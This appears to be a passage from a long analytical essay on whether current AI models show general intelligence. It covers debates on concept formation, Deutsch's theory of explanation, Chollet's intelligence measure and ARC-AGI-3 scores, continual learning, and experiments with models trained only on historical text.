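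Neither convinced the other, though Demski lowered his estimate of the chance of an AI capable of rapid self-improvement by 2030 from about 50% to about 30%. The proofs of 2026 don't settle the dispute, because a proof can rely entirely on existing concepts. For example, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, but Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) traced the crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians, at least in retrospect, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*.

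### Concepts as combinations worth keeping

Some commenters on LessWrong deny that concept formation is a separate ability. One of them argued that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very smart people can handle more complexity at a time, have better building blocks (including some for making new ones), and search more efficiently for useful ones. The commenter thought current models already had nearly all the tools of a moderately smart person, and mainly lacked persistence with long plans and the habit of noticing when their own thinking had become superficial.

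Better building blocks can make a search much shorter. Suppose a result consists of six ideas in the right order, taken from a stock of 1,000. There are 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ sequences to search. Now suppose someone has noticed that the first three ideas work well together, and so do the last three, and has added each trio to the stock as a single concept. The result is then a sequence of two items from a stock of 1,002, and there are only about a million such sequences. Finding the trios also takes some searching, but there are only 1,000³ = 10⁹ of them. The difficulty is picking the right two from that billion before knowing what they will be useful for.

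If a new concept is a combination that someone has decided to keep, the two sides disagree mainly about whether LLMs can decide well which combinations to keep. The commenter asked Benson-Tilsen whether he would accept this account and thought only that nobody had yet built an efficient enough search. He didn't accept it, and was baffled that anyone thought current models had nearly all of a person's tools.

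Benson-Tilsen had already shown how easy it is to produce new combinations. A topological space is a set with just enough structure to define continuity. A short program could define kinds of topological space by filling in a template, such as spaces in which any subset with property P also has property Q. A list of 100 properties would yield 9,900 definitions. He guessed that some would be new and even useful, but this wouldn't impress him. He would have found it "pretty crazy" if an LLM had invented a standard notion of curvature before any person did.

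One can object that hardly any human has produced a concept like that either, which is why Chen and colleagues did not require AI to make revolutionary discoveries. Benson-Tilsen has a good answer. He thinks that nearly all children have nearly all of the intelligence that matters, and that we overlook how much a child does to construct her world. Her concept of a chair is originary even though it isn't new, so ordinary people pass his test easily.

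But this answer makes LLMs hard to test. We can see that a child treats chairs as one kind of thing before she knows the word. An LLM has trained on text about almost everything, so we can usually recognize an idea as its own only if nobody has had that idea before. In practice, then, we hold LLMs to the standard of a scientist, which is much higher than the one we use for children. An experimenter could avoid this problem by removing a concept from the training text and seeing whether the model reinvents it, as Benson-Tilsen once suggested doing with angular momentum.

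Another commenter, who used to see concept formation as a big obstacle to AGI, decided that it hardly matters. People rarely invent powerful new concepts, and such concepts spread slowly, so an AI that used existing ones with enough skill might far surpass human abilities without inventing any. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether current models can form new concepts.

### What would change Benson-Tilsen's mind

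In the 2025 dialogue, Benson-Tilsen listed three things that LLMs probably would not do in the next few years: come up with many mathematical concepts of their own that mathematicians found as interesting and relevant as those of human colleagues, do insightful science on their own, and match the performance of then-current LLMs with 1/300 of the training data.

He thought later that he should perhaps have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less data. He had in mind ten times the number of books a well-read person has read by age 40. If that person has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, ten times as much is 2 billion words, or about 2.7 billion tokens. A training text of 10 trillion tokens is about 3,700 times as long.

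A few months later he took part in Doom Debates' *Is AGI Really Decades Away?* (2025), where one proposed test was to prove Cantor's theorem from scratch. In an earlier version, the AI would get the axioms of set theory and could practice on problems it generated, but would see no human mathematics. Cantor's theorem states that every set has more subsets than elements. To prove it, suppose each element x of a set S is paired with a subset f(x). Let D be the set of all x that do not belong to their own f(x). If D were paired with some element d, then d would belong to D exactly when it did not belong to D, which is impossible. So D is not paired with any element, and no such pairing can cover all the subsets.

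This proof takes a minute to check. The hard part is thinking of D, an idea mathematicians have since reused in many other proofs. Even so, Benson-Tilsen was not confident that an AI would fail this test. He calls work "algebraic" if, roughly, it can be done by manipulating material one already has, and he expects AI to do very impressive algebraic work. He saw AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, as an example. A single short theorem might need little beyond that kind of work. He would be much more surprised if an AI reinvented most of the definitions mathematicians use.

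Readers pressed him for a criterion that others could apply. One suggested his view implied that no LLM would soon produce a new concept used by more than 10% of people in a field, or one that appeared in a widely cited paper. He roughly agreed, but allowed for "lame edge cases" in which an LLM helped to find one. He would consider AGI substantially closer if a model produced new concepts at a rate and quality comparable to a human scientist's in a field that needed them.

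After a discussion with another commenter, he conceded a little more. He now thought it plausible that AI would show some impoverished or partial concept formation and occasionally produce something new, because feedback on some parts of the process can arrive fairly quickly. His overall picture did not change much, and he would still be surprised if AI formed large numbers of concepts as useful as people's.

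A reader asked whether he had changed his mind after AI systems solved a few of Erdős's open problems. He answered, "Very little / hard to evaluate." He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts from the models' reasoning and using them in further theory. But he added that even "a novel math concept" that mathematicians find interesting might be too loose a category, since it could include examples that are not much of a step towards general intelligence.

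His small concessions fit his prediction, because he had said "many" concepts from the start. His remark about loose categories is more of a problem, since it would let him discount the evidence he had asked for. He finds requests for precise criteria frustrating because a system can meet the wording of a criterion without meeting its intent. For instance, developers could train a small model on the internal activity of a large one and announce that it had needed very little data. The complaint is fair, but anyone who makes it should say beforehand which shortcuts don't count. The rate at which mathematicians adopt concepts from AI is still a reasonable test, because it depends on the judgment of people who have no stake in his argument.

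### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, also denies that progress with systems like LLMs brings us closer to AGI, but he argues from a theory of knowledge. He is certain that AGI is possible. He says he proved in the 1980s that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. Since a brain is a physical system, he concludes that some program must have a brain's abilities.

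In his essay *Creative blocks*, written well before the first LLMs, David Deutsch argued that the ability that distinguishes human brains is different in kind from everything else programs do, and that nobody can specify it in the usual way. A programmer can specify what a chess program should do by defining the legal moves and what counts as a win, but no one can list in advance the explanations a thinker should come up with, because they would need to have those explanations already.

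Deutsch considers people universal explainers, meaning that a person can in principle come to understand anything that anyone can explain. He thinks apes lack this ability. His essay for the Oxford Martin School cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which learn useful behaviors from one another without understanding what the behaviors are for.

An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that more than a fifth of American adults can't find the expiry date on a driver's license or add up a bank deposit slip, so they could hardly explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that some people with brain damage would need better hardware as well as a better program, but he did not think this could be true of so many people. So in his theory, the others could learn these things even if they never do. This makes the theory hard to test, because a person's failure to learn something doesn't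 count as evidence against their universality. Anyone who treats an LLM's failures as evidence that it isn't universal needs to explain why the two cases differ.

Deutsch finds that reason in how explanations arise. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that scientific theories are "bold conjectures", in the words of the editor's introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). In his view, scientists guess at theories and use evidence only to test them. Suppose a program has learned every sunrise and sunset ever recorded in Oxford. It could predict tomorrow's sunrise there very accurately, but the records don't include the fact that the Earth is a tilted, spinning ball. Someone who guesses that it is can work out that the sun stays up for about six months at the North Pole, where none of the records came from.

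If general intelligence is the ability to create explanations, and explanations don't come from data, then a system that only extracts patterns from data can't be generally intelligent however accurate it gets. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* reports that Deutsch concluded in a talk that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that an AI, as a computer program, is even "the opposite of AGI".

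This argument confuses the goal of training with what the trained system does. Evolution selected our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet it produced brains that can explain how stars shine. Training a network to predict text could likewise produce one that makes conjectures, if conjectures help it predict. Reinforcement learning also somewhat resembles Popper's method, since a program tests the model's guesses and rejects most of them.

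A commenter on *Creative blocks* argued that creativity must use some form of search, and that there can be no shortcut because of the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. But most possible problems are pure noise. Real ones have structure, so some methods can do far better than others. If guessing at explanations is a kind of search, nothing in Popper's account rules out a neural network doing it, though that doesn't mean current ones do it well. In another LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a reader objected to Deutsch's claim that the field had made no progress at all in six decades, citing the development of programs that reason with probabilities.

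### Where the two arguments part

Deutsch thinks explanations cannot, even in principle, be derived from data, while Benson-Tilsen objects to how today's systems learn. Benson-Tilsen thinks a general intelligence needs several algorithmic ideas that nobody has clearly shown we have, but that a future system might form concepts from the same world a child sees. He also thinks intelligence comes in degrees, and credits a trained LLM with a tiny amount of the fluid intelligence that people use on unfamiliar problems. Deutsch's claim that explainers are universal leaves little room for a system that can explain only some things. Benson-Tilsen would therefore have to adjust his view only modestly if an LLM formed a few good concepts, but one clear case of a model creating a deep explanation would be a serious problem for Deutsch's view.

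Deutsch and Benson-Tilsen would also look for different evidence, because Deutsch cares about why a thinker took up a problem. He told The Decoder (*Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*) that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". He says that telling people's story is how we know they are general intelligences. Benson-Tilsen's criteria don't require a system to choose its own motives. He would be impressed by a model that produced concepts at a scientist's rate, even if someone had assigned it the field.

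In September 2025 Sam Altman proposed a test to Deutsch, as reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*. Altman asked him to imagine that a future GPT-8 had worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity, and could explain how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing.

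In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a candidate framework for quantizing gravity. But human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies in such work, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Even if the framework is correct, it would not pass the test that Deutsch accepted, because the systems did not choose the problem. Benson-Tilsen would care more about whether the framework contains a new concept that physicists go on to use, and whether an AI or a person came up with that concept.

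## Learning an unfamiliar task

Everyone learns unfamiliar things, such as a card game or the controls of a rented car. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it needs less experience and built-in knowledge to become good at those tasks.

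### Skill that a developer can buy

Chollet argued that developers can raise a system's skill at a known task without making it any better at learning. They can build in knowledge, as the programmers of Deep Blue did for chess, or add training data. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found within days reliable ways to win. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

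He described an even cruder system, which stores a huge number of game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game without getting any better at generalizing.

His formula therefore divides what a system achieves by what it had to go on. For each task, it is roughly

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

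Chollet measures the last three terms against the shortest program that does the task well. Priors are the share of that program's information that the system starts with. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, on the same scale. Generalization difficulty is the share of the program still left to write, given the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly. The system's intelligence is an average over the tasks in the chosen range.

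Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain board game well is 1,000 bits long. Ana and Ben have both played other board games, which gives them 100 of those bits, so their priors are 0.1. Ana learns to play well from practice that gives her 300 bits of relevant information, while Ben needs 900. For simplicity, assume that both reach a skill of 1 and that the generalization difficulty is 0.5. Ana then scores (1 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25 and Ben scores (1 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. They play equally well, but for this game Ana is two and a half times as intelligent. If a programmer writes all 1,000 bits into a machine, the machine doesn't have to generalize, so it scores 0 however well it plays.

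Nobody can calculate these scores for real systems, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's. Chollet meant the formula as a guide for designing tests. He also holds that general intelligence is a matter of degree. Even human intelligence is general only over a certain range. For example, people are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three and very bad in four.

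### From puzzles to games

The first ARC test, ARC-AGI-1, came out with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on knowledge that people seem to be born with, for example that objects persist and that a shape has an inside and an outside. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

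*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the later history. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of handwritten operations. LLMs did poorly until late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 models began to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that require several steps or rules in sequence. These puzzles take a person about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for the older ones.

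Models now solve nearly all the puzzles in both versions, but the foundation suspects that some of this skill comes from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote in its reasoning that the number 3 stood for green. That is correct in ARC's color code, but the prompt contained no reference to ARC or the code.

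ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, what the keys do or how to win. AI systems get a prompt that tells them little more than that they are playing a game and the goal is to win. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and deliberately made the private games different from the 25 public ones.

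The score depends on how many actions the player takes, not on how much it reasons between them. If people typically finish a level in *h* actions and the AI needs *a* actions, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, up to a cap. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so an AI that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40% overall.

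The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. A typical person would score below 100%, but still far above the best AI model in March, Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%.

### Astra's two scores

Less than six months later, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the 55 games it reserves for commercial models. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness called the Provider Adapter.

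The difference lies in what Astra kept from one move to the next. In the Standard harness, it kept only the notes it wrote, and the rest of its reasoning disappeared after every move. The Provider Adapter preserved that hidden reasoning and compacted the record when it got long. The headline figures also come from different reasoning settings, but this hardly matters, because the gap remains when the settings match. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With the setting at "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively.

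The 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people, because the Provider Adapter lets the model keep using its own earlier thoughts, as the human players could. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discounts that score because of the gap between the two results. A harness can certainly be responsible for a high score. Researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game while leaving it at 0% on another. But the Provider Adapter contains no strategies for the games. The 62.7% still reflects a real weakness, since Astra often failed to write down what it would need later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with only its own notes, and now reports both figures.

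With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually acts about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI to still need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for positions, rules and plans. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a navigation program for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Although mazes and patrols are familiar ideas, Astra had to discover which of them applied, and it did so in fewer moves than people needed.

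Other models have since caught up. These are some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
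| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

GPT-5.6 was nearly as good as GPT-6 at the puzzles but scored below 8% on the games, so skill at working out a rule from examples did not guarantee skill at exploring. The list doesn't separate the two harnesses, so some of the jump to GPT-6 may come from the change of harness. Small systems remain far behind. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported a score of 16.53 in the ARC-AGI-3 competition, where programs run offline on a single graphics processor for at most nine hours.

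ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated after Astra's success that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize is considering how its next tests could measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI systems, including itself. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games. Such training would be less useful because the private games differ from the public ones, but outsiders can't rule it out.

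### Learning that lasts

Astra carries what it learns from one level to the next, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether playing forty-nine games improves its performance on the fiftieth. Improving from game to game would require continual learning, meaning lasting change while a system is in use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that in the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones, and the neocortex learns more gradually. LLMs have no counterpart to the hippocampus, and many researchers consider this a major obstacle to AGI.

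Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic interference. The researcher Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that this problem matters less than it used to, because large pretrained models forget much less than small ones. If they didn't, developers could not train them in so many different stages. He thinks the harder problem is getting models to use what they learn on one task to get better at others. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may improve her grasp of the earlier ones. LLMs still can't learn an entirely new field as efficiently as one might expect given the vast number of tasks they have trained on.

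Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to think that current methods can't produce this ability. His post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* concerns imitation learning, in which a model learns to produce what people would have produced, as in pretraining. What someone can do after studying a subject for months depends on a long series of changes in her. An LLM's weights are fixed while it is in use, so to imitate her it would have to work out the combined effect of those changes within its temporary calculations. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find that effect is to run the learning process itself, with real changes to the weights. The ability to learn would then come from that process and not from imitation.

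Byrnes illustrates this with an LLM trained on text that contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and nothing that depends on it. He predicts that if the LLM were then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window, it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. The LLM has a limited number of layers to work through all this, and it starts again with the same weights for every token it writes. A human student's brain changes over a few weeks of study, so she can understand sentences that made no sense to her before.

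One commenter objected that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. Byrnes replied that such notes would only add to the textbook. Even if the student could send her notebook back in time, he argued, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the subject. The commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought further scaling might change this.

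Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model with fixed weights can learn unfamiliar rules and use them well. It doesn't refute Byrnes, because the designers built the games from ideas that everyone has, and most of the games take a person only a few minutes. Linear algebra, by contrast, has many layers of concepts that depend on one another. Nobody had run his experiment when he proposed it, and until someone does, his prediction rests mainly on reports that LLMs fall back on familiar concepts in very original work and get lost in idiosyncratic private code.

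His argument also leaves open whether developers could add a separate procedure that updates the weights. Another commenter mentioned that the company Sakana AI had trained a second network to turn a document directly into a small change to an LLM's weights. Byrnes did not consider this real continual learning.

Models may be able to handle unfamiliar tasks without changing their weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that notes, search tools and long context windows could make this possible, much as fixed wings let an airplane fly without flapping. It also gives reasons for doubt, such as the difficulty of finding the right information in a large store.

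Test results so far support the view that current AI systems lack general intelligence. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gained from experience, separately from what they could already do. The agents often relied too heavily on their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had learned. Agents with dedicated memory systems did worse than those that kept their earlier work in the context window, which suggests that a lack of storage was not the main problem.

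In October, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reported similar difficulties in professional work. More than 50 experts wrote tasks with five levels, each building on experience from the earlier ones. The best system passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. A system could fail a late level simply because that level is hard, so these figures don't isolate learning. Feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness, which is more direct evidence. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) isolates learning better by keeping the model the same and comparing ways of retaining experience with a control that erases everything between episodes.

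If Byrnes is right, AGI will need some new method, and many people infer that it must be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He doesn't discuss Byrnes or continual learning, and for the sake of argument he accepts that LLMs can't become AGI. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that says a wait that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In a common version, the chance of having to wait more than another t years is

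T / (T + t)

The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, is nine years old, so T is 9. That gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, T is 16, which gives a 25% chance within about five years. He adds that companies already have the computing power to scale up a new method quickly.

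This is a good answer to anyone who assumes a new paradigm must take decades. But the same formula gives a 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of the transformer will take more than 27 years, and that advance might not provide continual learning.

### How much data people and models need

Astra's training text was at least 37,000 times as long as everything a well-read 40-year-old has read, by the estimate Benson-Tilsen used. The known difference is far smaller for video. OpenAI reported more than a million hours of video, while a person awake 16 hours a day has seen about 117,000 hours of the world by age 20. The true amount of video may be much larger. The person could also act on what she saw.

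People start with an advantage too, because evolution shaped their brains. Chollet counts this as prior knowledge, but thinks people could inherit only what stayed useful over very long periods, such as a sense of how objects move. Reading and programming are too recent to be inherited this way, so evolution probably explains little of the difference in how much text people and AI systems learn from.

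On a single new game, however, Astra needed about half as many actions as people. This gives it a low figure for experience in Chollet's formula, but its training may have given it a high one for priors. Priors include only knowledge that helps with the particular game, and nobody can measure how much of Astra's knowledge does. Chollet wrote in 2019 that one should not use a test like his on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes, and Astra certainly has more. The human players also had prior knowledge, since they were adults with decades of experience of the world.

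Astra can therefore learn a new task quickly, after training that took an enormous amount of data. That need for data matters little to a company that wants an agent to operate unfamiliar software, because OpenAI has already done the training. It matters more in a young science with only a few dozen papers to train on. Even there, as Lampinen points out, a model that learns a field less efficiently than a mathematician may still find something new in it.

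## Experiments that separate recombination from generalization

When Astra masters an unfamiliar game, outsiders can't tell how much the game had in common with its training. The same is true of almost every test of a commercial model. To separate recombination from generalization, an experimenter must know what the model trained on, so that they can rule out memorized answers. The task must also be too different from the training examples for the model to solve it by interpolating between them. Finally, people who think models only recombine must expect a different result from people who think models do more, because otherwise the result won't change anyone's mind.

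Researchers can rarely meet these conditions with a frontier model, because its training data are very broad and its developer keeps them secret. Most of the better-controlled experiments therefore use small models that the researchers trained themselves, which makes it harder to tell what the results imply for Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Recognizing the answer

A test is contaminated when its answers, or something very close to them, were in the training data. One common remedy is to disguise the questions. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried this on an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion weights. In each case, the model saw two explanations of the same observations and had to identify the one that reinterpreted them. Three cases came from the history of science. In one, distant exploding stars look fainter than expected, which could mean that dark energy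 is speeding up the expansion of the universe or that gray dust is blocking some of the light. The researchers made up two more cases as controls. They presented each case with its real names, with every name replaced, and with the names replaced and the statistics removed.

| Case | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or gray dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
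| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two made-up cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Without the names, the model's overall accuracy was no better than the 50% that guessing would give. It still got relativity right every time, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognizable as relativity whatever the symbols are called. An experimenter who had disguised only that case might have concluded that the model could judge theories for itself.

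But the model's score also fell sharply when the names were removed from the made-up cases, whose history it can't have read. Names must therefore help in some way besides triggering a memory, perhaps by hinting at what a quantity measures. The study used one small model and twelve repeats per case, so we can learn little from it about how well LLMs judge theories, but it does show that renaming things is an unreliable way to control for contamination.

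In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues go further by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary, then asking models to reconstruct the solutions. But the discoveries are still in the models' training data, and a model may recognize one from the structure of the puzzle, as the smaller model recognized relativity from its algebra.

### Taking an idea out of the training data

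Benson-Tilsen suggested training an LLM on text that discusses momentum and rotation but never angular momentum. Developers would then give it some examples and time to think, and see whether it could answer questions about angular momentum correctly. He said he would be surprised and impressed if it could.

He contrasted this with a much easier test, in which one list contains things that are red and smaller than a microwave, and another contains everything else. He guessed that an LLM could work out the rule and sort a new item. The category may be new, but it only joins two familiar conditions with "and".

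Angular momentum is a harder concept for a model to discover. At its closest, the Earth is about 147.1 million kilometers from the Sun and moves at about 30.29 kilometers per second. At its farthest, it is about 152.1 million kilometers away and moves at 29.29 kilometers per second. Distance times speed is almost the same at both points, about 4,455 in these units. The same law explains why a skater spins faster when she pulls in her arms. A model would have to identify a quantity that stays constant in cases that look quite different, and then apply it to other cases.

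A LessWrong commenter expected a near-future reasoning model to manage this. Given several problems to which angular momentum applied, the model would notice that the expression r × p, which combines an object's position r and momentum p, kept recurring. Further problems could teach it to add up the quantity for several objects. Benson-Tilsen then called his own example underspecified and confused. The × is the cross product, a way of multiplying two vectors, and physicists had worked on angular momentum in great detail before anyone defined it explicitly. Leaving the cross product in the training text would give the model help that those physicists didn't have, but removing it would also mean removing much else that depends on it. He concluded that most concepts are spread out over intellectual history, without clear boundaries.

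That makes the experiment harder to interpret, but still potentially useful. Researchers could train several models, deleting more of the surrounding material each time, to learn how much of it a model needs to find the idea. The main obstacle is cost, since each version requires a new pretraining run.

If a model is trained only on material from before a cutoff date, the experimenter doesn't have to decide what to delete. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

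If a model passed, hardly anyone would still deny that AI can do deep science, but some might call the result recombination, because the model's training text would include special relativity, Einstein's argument that gravity bends light, and the geometry of curved spaces, all of which existed by 1911. We would learn less from a failure, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed too. Hassabis's test could therefore establish that a system has general intelligence, but not that it lacks it.

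*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which an AI tries to rediscover any of several known breakthroughs. The AI could request experiments, and the examiners would give it results only for those that were possible at the time of the original discovery. This is fairer, since scientists can usually collect new data when they have a new idea.

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind expects current LLMs to fail such tests. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he says that generative AI has mastered induction (finding patterns in data) and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction (proposing a new hypothesis to explain something). His case study is general relativity, which Einstein developed from so few observations that a theory of creativity as data compression can't easily explain how he did it.

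Zahavy is right that Einstein didn't find general relativity by fitting a curve to measurements, but Einstein did have requirements to guide him. His theory had to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and with special relativity where there is no gravity, which rules out most candidates. A model that reasons at length can propose a hypothesis, check it against such requirements and try another. Zahavy's argument can't settle whether it would ever propose the right one, which is an empirical question.

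### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have now trained what the AI researcher Owain Evans calls "vintage" models, which learn from old text. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried almost exactly what Hassabis had in mind. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and looked for signs of quantum mechanics and relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"), summarizes a *Nature* report on the results. Hla described to the model physical effects that were already observable at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity.

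The model mostly failed. It produced plausible physics for the period but didn't follow how the phenomena were connected. At best, it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in separate quanta. Even that may not have been a discovery, because Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and any large collection of nineteenth-century physics would mention his theory. Einstein used his idea to predict how the energy of the electrons that light ejects from metal depends on the light's color, but the model did nothing further with its suggestion.

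The largest vintage model of early 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion weights. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). They suggested testing such models on later inventions, such as Sikorsky's helicopter, Turing's theoretical computer and the photocopier. When they released talkie in April, they reported a more modest experiment that tested whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn to program.

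Each model in this experiment got a few short Python programs as examples and 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which includes a lot of code, but they improved slowly with size. The vintage models' correct programs were all either one line long or small changes to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

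Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It might, but a system that copied the example and changed one symbol would also succeed sometimes, and the model had 100 attempts. There is stronger evidence that a model with no programs in its training data can write a little valid Python after seeing a few examples. That is a small step outside the training distribution, and far from inventing a new concept.

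Modern information also gets into the training data of vintage models. Old books come with modern introductions, libraries record wrong dates, and the best transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues wrote a program to filter out such material, but an earlier version of talkie could still list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed in the 1930s. The 13-billion-weight model can give some accurate details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. If it described a helicopter, researchers would have to check whether its training data had mentioned one.

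Developers can also introduce modern knowledge when they teach a vintage model to hold a conversation. Claude models judged talkie's answers and supplied one side of its practice conversations. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) points out that one vintage model, GPT-1900, learned to follow instructions from answers that a modern LLM had written freely. The paper's own model, TypewriterLM, learned to follow instructions only from answers whose wording came from historical sources.

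The failures of vintage models are hard to interpret because the models are weak in general. TypewriterLM does about as well as the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles. Even the largest vintage models correctly recall only a modest share of events from before their cutoff dates. Astra trained on more than 38 times as much text as Talkie, and much of Talkie's text contained scanning errors. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on machine-transcribed old text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

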